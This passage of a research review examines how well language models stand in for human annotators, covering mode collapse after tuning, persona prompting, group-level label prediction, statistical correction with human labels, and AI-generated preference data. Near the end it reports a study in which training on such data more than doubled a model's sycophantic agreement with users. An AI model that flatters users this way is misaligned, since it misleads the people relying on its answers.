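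### Human choices in hundreds of experiments

Asking a model to pick A 70% of the time is an odd request, and a model could fail at it while still predicting people well. The largest comparison of base and tuned models uses real human choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured the probability each model gave to each participant's responses.

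Their score is the negative log of that probability, averaged over responses, so lower is better. It heavily penalizes false certainty. If people split 60/40 on a question, a model that predicts 60/40 scores 0.67, and one that predicts 98/2 scores 1.58, even though both correctly identify the more popular answer.

Tuned models were worse at predicting people than their base models in almost every direct comparison, across three families and a range of sizes. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it has grown over time. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so the growing gap doesn't mean that newer tuned models are worse at predicting people than older ones.

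Binz and colleagues also found that tuned models picked the human answer less often. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, since it would distort the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. Post-training can therefore change which label a model annotator ranks first, as well as make the second less likely. The experiments covered many kinds of behaviour, and the effect was largest in reasoning and language tasks, so its size for moral labels is uncertain.

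Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details made almost no difference to its predictions (between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). Persona prompting also had weak results on the Reddit dilemmas.

### Asking for the whole spread at once

The tuned model still retains some of the variety missing from its answers. When Jang's team asked GPT-4o to state the proportions instead of picking one answer at a time, its error on the artificial tasks fell from about 0.5 to 0.03. That is an easy test, since the model only had to repeat proportions it had just been given in the prompt.

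The team's test on real opinions is more convincing. It used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, whose mix of race, sex, age, education, income and party came from a Pew survey. In the other, the team asked it in a single request to estimate what share of the public would choose each answer. The error was 0.46 with personas and 0.22 with the direct estimate.

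Jang and colleagues also found that 57% of the persona and question combinations they tested produced the same answer in all 50 repetitions. They treat this as a failure, though a real person asked the same question 50 times would probably be consistent too. The more serious problem is that 100 personas together fell far short of the public's spread of answers. Shuffling the order of the options and varying the wording reduced the error by 21%, but some of that gain may come from random variation rather than a more accurate representation of who believes what.

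Verbalized sampling is a similar technique for longer text. Instead of requesting one joke about coffee, for example, the prompt asks for five with a probability for each. According to Zhang and Yu's team, a model whose answers have collapsed will give its most typical reply to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but its most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

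On the poem task, verbalized sampling kept the fully tuned Tulu model at about 30% on the variety scale, compared with about 11% for ordinary prompting. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. People also rated how different the jokes in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 with ordinary prompting and 3.01 with verbalized sampling.

Asking for a list seems to matter more than asking for probabilities. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93 in the same evaluation. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed about as well as, or worse than, plainly asking for every possible answer. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those answers when asked for up to 100, and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities.

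When Zhang and Yu's team used one of these methods to ask Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a collection of web text. Web text is a reasonable target for naming states but a poor one for moral labels, because the people who write most online are not a representative sample of those whose judgment the labels should reflect.

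### How uniform are different models?

A panel of several models can restore some variety only if the models have lost different answers, and *Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known evidence that they often lose the same ones. Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 open-ended requests 50 times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using software that turns text into numbers. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced variations on "time is a river", with a smaller group around "time is a weaver".

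Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are judged against too low a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compares them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer's team measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs were above 0.8.

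Some of the effect survives this correction. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. The metaphors were also very concentrated, but with one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones rather than the two clusters the original paper described. Schaeffer's team obtained the answers of 43 of the original models and found a river in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. In their own sample from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5%. This pattern is arguably closer to the usual meaning of mode collapse than two clusters would be.

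Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people asked for a metaphor might well favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also dispute the original paper's conclusion that the problem has to be fixed in training. In their tests, five rewordings of the request, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, made the answers more varied by most measures. It is less clear whether the ideas became more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers could not be classified.

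The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In the current text of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues say that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline, and they present changes to training as one part of a solution. There is good evidence that different models' answers overlap a lot, but no good estimate of whether they overlap more than people's answers do. For moral judgments, there is at least some human comparison. Machidon's team found that three leading models cited more similar reasons than three people did.

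### Lost variety in text and in labels

Poems, metaphors and chat replies are an imperfect guide to labels, because a long answer can become less varied without losing any point of view. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) showed this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* with an old model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They asked the base model and the tuned chat version 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, five times each.

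The chat version's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's and resembled each other more. Lake's team then looked for information that appeared in the base model's answers but not in the chat version's. On a second set of open-ended questions, the missing material was mostly unhelpful, such as irrelevant text or stray computer code. The useful points that the base model had scattered over several answers tended to appear together in one answer from the chat version. (GPT-4 did most of this assessment, and it may be partial to chat-style prose.)

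The stances changed in the same way. Most of the base model's answers said either yes or no, while most of the chat version's presented both sides. The chat version was also much more consistent across repeated answers. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning moves the variety from the set of answers into each answer. That is probably an improvement for a reader who wants to understand a controversy.

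A model that would have written a balanced paragraph must drop one side when it has to label an act "wrong" or "not wrong". If it drops the same side every time, the other reading disappears from the dataset. Removing a base model's stray computer code loses nothing useful, but "wrong" is not a low-quality answer when 40% of careful readers call an act wrong, so quality control doesn't justify removing it.

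Narrowing also matters more when there are few options. A model that tells only the hundred most typical stories out of millions still offers some variety, but a model that always picks the same one of two labels offers none, and the label it drops may be the one that most members of a minority would have chosen. Tests on survey answers and experimental choices, which also have few options, are therefore better evidence about labelling than tests on poems and metaphors. The effects in these tests are also less dramatic, small on average in Binz's data but large in some of Jang's tasks.

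### Models that vary too much

Tuned models don't always vary too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

collision = Σ p(x)²

The ratio is the model's collision rate, the chance that two of its answers match, divided by the human rate. If people split 60/40, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that splits 98/2 gives matching answers 96% of the time, so the ratio is 0.96 / 0.52, or about 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

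The team tested four small tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on three opinion surveys. Three of the models varied too little, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level. The narrowing was worst on the World Values Survey, the only one of the surveys that covers many countries. When the models wrote short computer programs instead, both Qwen models varied more than human programmers and both Gemma models varied less.

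The argument that answers are too varied thus rests on computer programs, where too much variety means something different from too many moral opinions. The survey results still show that how much tuning narrows answers depends heavily on the model, and that a small tuned model can give answers about as varied as people's without any special treatment.

Skobelev and colleagues then trained each model further on individual people's survey answers. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys. On the programming task, more training on human solutions also moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. The method was supervised fine-tuning, which had reduced variety in Tulu and OLMo, but here the examples came from many people who disagreed instead of being answers that developers wanted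 an assistant to imitate.

After only a little training, Qwen3.5-2B went from near the human level to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. A team that trains on only a few hundred labels could therefore narrow a model whose answers were fairly well spread.

A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee accurate labels, because collision, like label entropy, ignores which label has which share of the answers. A model can show the right amount of disagreement while most of its answers give the wrong label, so anyone who retrains a model this way also needs to check the share of each label. Both the training and the check require human labels from the population in question.

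## Asking a model to predict how a group would label

Asking a tuned model for the whole spread of opinion recovers some of the variety missing from its own answers. Perspective-taking applies the same idea to a named group. For example, a researcher asks what percentage of women would call a comment toxic, rather than whether it is toxic.

The case for model annotators is strongest when the model is asked to predict how a group would label. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that people have no special access to their own group's average label. A woman knows whether she finds a comment toxic, but she has to guess what other women think, and a model's guess may be better than hers.

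### When one guess is worth 24 labels

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a group's average label is the share of its members who would say "yes". One random member's own label is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that share. In the invented example from the start, 40% of all annotators call an act wrong. A single label then misses the true share by either 0.6 or 0.4, and the average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. For k random labels and a true share p, the general formula is:

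average squared error = p(1 − p) / k

Suppose 40% of a population calls an act wrong and a model guesses 30%. The guess misses by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01. Averaging the labels of 24 randomly chosen people gives the same expected squared error (0.24 / 24). But 80% of the minority calls the act wrong, so the same guess has a squared error of 0.25 for that group. That is worse than using a single minority member's label, which has an expected squared error of 0.16.

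| Estimate | Squared error for the whole population (40% say "wrong") | Squared error for the minority (80% say "wrong") |
|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses 30% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| One label from the group itself | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Five labels from the group itself | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 24 labels from the group itself | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Five labels from the whole population | 0.048 | 0.21 |

The last row shows what many projects have. Five people from the general public are also a poor guide to the minority's view, only slightly better than the model.

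### Bias, variance and correlation

Amin's team split the error of any set of estimates into three parts. For the average of k estimates:

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is the average error of the estimates. V is their variance, or how widely they scatter around their average. The correlation γ measures the extent to which different annotators make the same mistakes.

Adding annotators shrinks only the last term. Suppose that people's guesses of a group's view are 10 points too low on average, with a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.25. One guess has a mean squared error of 0.05 (0.01 from squared bias, 0.01 from shared variance and 0.03 from independent variance). Averaging ten guesses reduces the error to 0.023, but it stays above 0.02 however many are added. Direct labels from random members of the group have no bias and no correlation, so their error keeps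 falling towards zero.

A model's predictions of how a group would label vary little when repeated, so nearly all of its error is bias. The model is therefore more accurate than an estimate from a few human labels, but it loses this advantage as more labels are collected.

### What the toxicity test found

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments. For each comment, about 55 women and 54 men had said whether they themselves found it toxic, and the team collected labels from about 15 non-binary people. The team treated the average within each group as the correct answer. Other people and the models then estimated these averages without seeing the labels.

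For all three groups, one guess from a GPT model had a lower error than one person's guess. The model's guess was about as accurate in predicting women's judgments as the average of three to five women's own labels.

This is not a high standard for any single comment. If women split 60/40 on a comment, the average of four labels typically misses by √(0.24 / 4), or about 24 percentage points. But many datasets, including the Reddit corpus and each national panel in CREHate, have three to five labels per text, so the model compares well with normal practice.

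The people who guessed tended to underestimate how many members of a group would call a comment toxic. Women were noticeably worse than men at predicting men's judgments, while men lost less accuracy when predicting women's. The models' accuracy varied less from group to group.

Amin and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of bias. An annotator can have the wrong picture of who belongs to a group, or can turn a correct picture into the wrong number. If each bias makes an estimate 10 points too low, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, twice what the two would contribute separately (0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02). If one makes it 10 points too low and the other 10 points too high, they cancel. The researchers argue that a person's own identity tends to push both biases in the same direction, because people picture others like themselves and then judge by their own standards, while a model's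 two biases come from different stages of training and are less likely to match. This is plausible, but the experiment measures only the total bias, so it can't confirm the explanation.

### Narrower and rarer groups

Models' predictions became less accurate as the group became more specific. Amin's team used a dataset in which more than 100 people had judged whether each of a chatbot's replies was safe. All 16 models had larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people in general, and larger errors still for college-educated Black and Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with White raters.

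Some of this increase probably comes from noise in small groups' averages, as with the racial gaps in offensiveness labels. With 12 raters who split 60/40, noise adds 0.24 / 12 = 0.02 to the squared error of any estimate, even a perfect one. The same noise makes models look somewhat worse at predicting the judgments of non-binary people, with 15 labels per comment, than those of women, with 55.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Several models had smaller errors for Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education than for Generation Z as a whole, although the narrower group must have had fewer raters. Amin and colleagues suggest that young men write a lot of the text that models learn from. A model's error may depend more on how well its training text covers a group than on how many demographic terms describe the group.

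A low error also doesn't show that a model can distinguish between groups. A model that gives the same estimate for men and non-binary people will do well on both whenever the two groups mostly agree. For each comment, Amin's team therefore calculated the true difference between two groups' averages and the difference between an annotator's estimates of those averages, then correlated these differences across comments.

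For women and men, the best models scored 0.34 and 0.31, and people estimating their own group's view scored 0.27, but the differences were not statistically significant. For men and non-binary people, the human score was 0.31, and most models scored much lower. DeepSeek-R1 32B scored 0.05, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.08 at its highest reasoning setting. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human score.

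With 19 models in the comparison, any one of these results could be due to chance, and 0.31 is a modest correlation. Still, the models were good at estimating roughly how toxic people find a comment and much worse at estimating where a small group differs from everyone else. This matters for minority views because those differences are the main reason to ask about a small group separately.

### Tuning makes guesses steadier and more biased

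Amin's team also compared base models with tuned versions of the same models. Tuning cut the variance enormously and generally increased the bias.

| Model | Bias, base | Bias, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

If these were the only errors, one guess from the tuned Gemma would have a squared error of about 0.011, against 0.033 for the base model. Averaging four independent guesses would lower the base model's error to about 0.008, but the tuned model's only to about 0.010. A researcher who can collect several guesses might therefore do better with a base model.

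The real errors are larger, however, because these figures average the bias over all comments, so overestimates cancel underestimates. If these figures were the full error, the Ministral base model would be slightly better than the tuned one even on a single guess, but Amin and colleagues report that tuned models had the lower error. Base models can also be hard to use. The largest Gemma base model gave a usable answer for only 19 of the 120 comments.

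The researchers suggest that safety training makes models overestimate how many people will call a comment toxic. Some models do err in that direction, but tuning changes many things at once, so safety training may not be the cause.

### Predicting which texts divide people

Some projects need to know which texts people disagree about, so that a person can check them. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict this disagreement. Their 60 settings combined five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of getting a model to predict how people's labels would split. The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions.

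One of their measures was the average share gap. The other was variance correlation, which compares how divided people are with how divided the model estimates them to be:

variance correlation = correlation across texts between p(1 − p) and m(1 − m)

Here p is the share of people who chose a label, and m is the model's estimate of that share. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0 when everyone agrees and peaks at 0.25 when people are evenly split. A high correlation means that the model identifies the divisive texts, but the correlation, like label entropy, does not depend on which label has the majority.

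Asking a model to state how a group's labels would split worked far better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers, because a tuned model mostly repeats its most likely label. The stated split did better in 95% of 120 matched comparisons on variance correlation and in 92.5% on the share gap. Asking ten times was better only at identifying the majority label.

Even when models stated how they expected labels to split, their answers only weakly predicted disagreement. Without worked examples, average variance correlations ranged from about 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55 on hate speech, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. On chatbot preferences, the smaller model reached only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best language model.

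Ni's team then looked only at texts on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. They compared ordinary tuned models with models trained by reinforcement learning on answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table gives the average share gap across the five datasets.

| Kind of model | Without worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
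| Ordinary tuned model, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary tuned model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Model trained on checkable answers | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The models trained on checkable answers won only 18% of the matched comparisons on these texts. But the average differences were small, and without worked examples these models did slightly better than ordinary models that answered directly. Having an ordinary model reason step by step gave the clearest gain.

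None of these averages is good. On texts this divisive, always answering "50%" would give a share gap of at most 0.17. That rule would be useless on a normal mix of texts, where people mostly agree, but the comparison shows how often the models predicted a consensus that didn't exist.

### Why reasoning can lead a model to the wrong question

Amin and colleagues also found that reasoning could make estimates worse. In models' written reasoning, they saw what they call criterion drift, in which a model stops estimating how people would label a comment and starts deciding whether the comment meets the definition.

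One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but 89% did. They apparently reacted to the hostility, whoever it was aimed at.

This downward drift with reasoning can make a model more or less accurate, depending on its existing bias. Non-binary annotators called 63% of comments toxic on average. Qwen3 8B estimated 79% without reasoning, so the lower estimates it gave with reasoning were more accurate. Qwen3 32B's estimate was already slightly too low without reasoning, at 61%, and reasoning made it less accurate.

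Ni's team found a similar pattern in a sample of 40 texts on which two related DeepSeek models disagreed. In 85% of cases, the model trained on checkable answers focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way. The ordinary model focused more on differences between people. The prompt had told both models to consider disagreement, so a better-worded instruction may not be enough to fix this.

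Amin's team mostly switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while Ni's team also compared models with different training. Step-by-step reasoning helped ordinary tuned models, so longer reasoning is probably not harmful in itself. Problems arise when a model reasons about which label is correct instead of about the people whose labels it is predicting.

Newer studies of related tasks don't find that reasoning does general harm either. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that reasoning barely changed how far five leading models agreed on moral verdicts, with an agreement score of 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other. In three of the five, it made judgments more consistent across demographic groups. However, the study tested the models' own verdicts, not their predictions of other people's. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which simulated individual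 survey respondents, reasoning raised the variance of Gemma 4's answers from 83% to 93% of the human level but changed no model's accuracy by more than two percentage points.

### Answering as a member of the group

In persona prompting, which resembles perspective-taking, the model answers as a member of the group, such as a Black woman, and researchers hope that many such answers will together reflect the group's view.

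Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models on the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points of a scale with the spread of a group's ratings. An average would have hidden some of the disagreement. For one comment about laws on women's bodies, four men all chose the second or third point, while two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups had the same average. (A yes-or-no label avoids this problem, because the share who say "yes" describes the whole split.)

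Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of 11 base models. Among the 12 tuned models, it improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two. The average effect on tuned models was close to zero only because gains for some groups offset losses for others.

The losses were largest for offensiveness. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as moving 30% of its answers one point further from theirs. The loss was 0.035 each for women and Asian annotators, and 0.087 for Black women.

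The profiles seem to make models exaggerate group differences. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their profile raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the "woman" profile raised ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but their profile raised the models' ratings.

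Occhipinti and colleagues summarize this as profiles helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. That fits the results for race and gender better than those for education, where profiles improved predictions for people with only a high-school education and worsened them for people with graduate degrees. Their other explanation covers more of the results. On offensiveness, nearly any profile raises a tuned model's ratings, which helps only if the ratings were too low.

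The noise that produces false gaps for small groups affects these results less, because each comparison uses the same human ratings with and without the profile. Without any profile, tuned models also matched White annotators better than Black annotators. This gap shrank but remained when both groups had the same number of ratings per text.

Giving the model a more detailed demographic profile doesn't reliably improve its predictions. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five small models. Agreement with human labels usually peaked with one to three attributes and fell with the full profile. The gains were largest for toxicity, where Mistral's agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and politics. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's score from 0.349 to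 0.252.

The peak is partly a product of the method. Eight attributes give 28 possible pairs and 56 possible trios but only one full profile, and the best of 56 attempts will usually beat a single attempt. A researcher without existing human labels couldn't tell which trio to use.

### Differences between people in the same group

Personas do even worse at reproducing disagreement within a group. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Korean citizens with real survey respondents. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, while two real people who matched on all four did so 4% to 8% of the time.

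The personas didn't get the differences between groups right either. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes how simulated respondents reproduce the part of people's answers that the persona explains, but not the stable differences between people who fit the same description. Demographic traits explain only a little of how people label moral content, so simulated respondents miss most of the variation in human labels.

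In the running example, 80% of the minority call an act wrong, so two random members give the same label 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the model labels the act "wrong" for every minority persona, any two personas always agree, and the labels leave out the fifth of the minority who disagree. Each label is reasonable on its own, but together they overstate how much the group agrees.

Asking each persona for probabilities instead of a single answer recovers some of the variety in people's answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer a survey question as 500 personas. When each persona had to choose one answer, some options that real people chose received no votes. Asking for probabilities gave those options some weight and roughly halved the average error. The prompt asked for what was "typical and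 plausible" for such a person, but removing that phrase did not make the single answers more varied.

Personas may also work least well when opinions diverge, which is when researchers need them most. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they are more effective when people's judgments are fairly consistent. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that, on questions from the World Values Survey, overall agreement could stay stable while errors moved from one group to another, so a good overall score does not guarantee accurate predictions for each group.

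For moral dilemmas, political personas have the clearest effects. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. Moral foundations theory predicts this pattern, but it is also the textbook stereotype. Americans' ratings of actual unfairness were unrelated to their politics, so a conservative persona that plays down unfairness may fit the theory better than real conservatives do.

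### Correcting a model with a few human labels

A small human sample can correct an estimate that no persona would fix. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, have a model label every text, collect human labels for some of them, and use the differences to adjust the model's average for each group. In its simplest form:

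corrected average = model's average + average of (human label − model's label)

Suppose a model estimates that 30% of the minority would call each act wrong. A researcher asks 25 minority members about one act each, and 20 say "wrong". Adding the average difference, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, to the model's estimate gives a corrected figure of 80%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

The model helps only if its estimates rise and fall with people's labels from one text to the next. If it gives the same estimate for every text, the result and its uncertainty are the same as from the 25 labels alone. The method corrects a group's average over the whole collection, but it does not correct the labels of individual texts.

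On offensiveness, GPT-5.2 with personas misjudged the average rating of people over 50 by 28.4 percentage points. The corrected estimate, which used about 26 labels from people over 50, was off by 5.2 points. Most of the benefit came from having some human labels, not from how Mehrotra and colleagues chose the annotators. They deliberately collected more labels from groups for which the model did badly, but choosing annotators at random gave a similar error for the over-50s (5.6 points) and a lower average error across all ages (3.9 points against 6.0).

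In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on three opinion surveys. Adding demographic details to the prompt did not consistently improve the match between the models' answer distributions and those of human respondents. Learning a correction to the whole distribution from human answers improved the match in 94.8% of settings, and one to ten example distributions were often enough.

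The correction may have achieved this partly by discarding the models' original answers. On the World Values Survey, the 15 combinations of the five main models and three ways of asking, all without demographic details, scored between 39.6 and 86.6 before the correction. Afterwards, nine of them scored exactly 80.3. The most likely reason is that the correction turned very different answers into nearly the same distribution. Such a distribution is safer than a badly wrong answer, but it contains little information about any particular group.

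### From toxicity to moral judgments

Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to moral or policy judgments without testing them there. Toxicity has a fairly clear definition, which their main prompt spelled out, and people share much of their sense of what is rude. Moral views differ more deeply, and the text that models learn from may cover some of them badly. (They add that in some settings the people affected should take part however accurate a model is.)

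The error formula shows how accurate a model would have to be. It does better than k random labels from the group when:

size of the model's miss < √(p(1 − p) / k)

When a group is evenly split on how to label an act, a model's prediction of the split has to be within 22 percentage points to be more accurate than polling five members, and within 7 to be more accurate than polling 50. When 95% of the group agree, the prediction has to be within 10 points to be more accurate than polling five.

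Models may be able to meet the lower standard for American opinion. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's direct estimates of Americans' answers to Pew surveys had an average error of 0.22. An estimate from three or four random respondents would have about the same average error on an evenly split yes-or-no question. But Pew publishes its results, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

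The standard is harder to meet for people whose values models already misjudge. Zewail and colleagues found that models underestimated moral concern in countries such as Nigeria and Morocco, which is a bias that repeated guesses can't remove. No test of moral verdicts appears to have as many labels per item from each group as Amin's test of toxicity. A team that wants to use a model this way could run a small test by asking 50 members of each relevant group about a few dozen acts. It would need to score the model separately for each group, because a model can predict the whole population's labels as well as 24 people do and still predict the minority's labels worse than one person does.

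## What is lost when model labels replace human ones in training data

Developers also train chatbots on labels, usually preferences between two answers, so skew or narrowing in one model's labels can pass into another model.

### From a label to a trained model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed how a model could supply these preferences. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, first had a chatbot criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained it on the rewritten versions. Then came the labelling:

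1. The chatbot wrote two answers to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. A model read both answers along with one principle from a short list, the "constitution", and chose the answer that fitted the principle better.
3. The team trained a reward model on these choices, mixed with human choices about which answers were more helpful.
4. They trained the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

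No person labelled any answer as harmful for this training. People influenced the result through about ten written principles and a few worked examples, instead of the tens of thousands of human labels used in earlier methods. Crowd workers still preferred the new chatbot to ones trained on human harm labels. This may be partly because the instructions had changed. Bai's team told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the workers who trained the older chatbots had rewarded evasive answers.

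A split of opinion can disappear at step 3. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B in each of 1,000 similar pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits the labels well will score A above B by ln(share for A / share for B).

| Who labels the 1,000 pairs | Labels for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| One random person per pair | 600 | 0.41 |
| The majority of five people per pair | 683 | 0.77 |
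| A model that picks A 95% of the time | 950 | 2.94 |
| A model that always picks A | 1,000 | As large as training allows |

Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other. Even one label per pair preserves that split if many different people supply the labels, because the minority view still shows up across the dataset. A model that always picks the majority answer removes the minority view, and tuning then widens the gap from human preferences further. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI labels as biased whenever the model's probability of preferring an answer differs from people's. By that definition, this model is biased even though it favours the same answer as most people.

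Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied model labelling on a much larger scale in *UltraFeedback*. They collected about 64,000 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained only on these scores matched human preferences in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four datasets.

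Adding human labels to the training data raised the average score to 71.0%. But the added labels came from three of the four sources used in the test, and nearly all the improvement was on those three. The score on the fourth barely moved (65.1% to 65.2%). The reward model apparently learned from the human labels what those particular groups of annotators liked, which GPT-4's scores had not captured.

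### Values written by GPT-4

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to build ValuePrism, a dataset that records more than one side of a moral question. For 31,000 human-written situations, GPT-4 listed 218,000 relevant values, rights and duties, and labelled whether each supported the act, opposed it or could do either. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

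In a sample of the dataset, all three crowd workers approved 91% of the entries. The team also recruited 613 people, with an emphasis on marginalized groups, who gave 31,000 judgments on whether they agreed with 683 of the entries. These judgments did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

This is good evidence against a large skew, but weaker evidence about small groups. A group that made up 5% of the participants would have about 31 members and supply about two judgments per entry. Agreement that honesty and friendship both matter also doesn't measure how many people would put friendship first. The crowd workers suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time, which could mean that the lists were nearly complete, or that approving a list is easier than adding to it.

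Sorensen and Jiang's team trained a smaller model on ValuePrism, and Russo's team later used that model to extract values from Reddit comments. The kinds of values GPT-4 tends to list therefore influenced a measurement of how varied human values are, which may have missed human reasons that GPT-4 rarely lists.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to make several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can help train future versions of Claude. Anthropic gave no figure in the announcement for how much of the preference data comes from Claude.

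For many of the preference pairs used to train the open model Olmo 3, the answer from a large model counted as better than the answer from a very small one, with no judge comparing them (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For other pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 longer conversations.

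That study also found that the smaller Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after training on these pairs. Pairs made by the size rule raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT-4.1 did. The result shows that a model can acquire a trait from preference labels that no person chose individually, though sycophancy is not a cultural skew.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss open model, describes a separate procedure for controversial topics. The developers wrote a charter of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional values and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. An average of 97.3% agreed with each principle, excluding neutral responses. A Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, then scored answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter.

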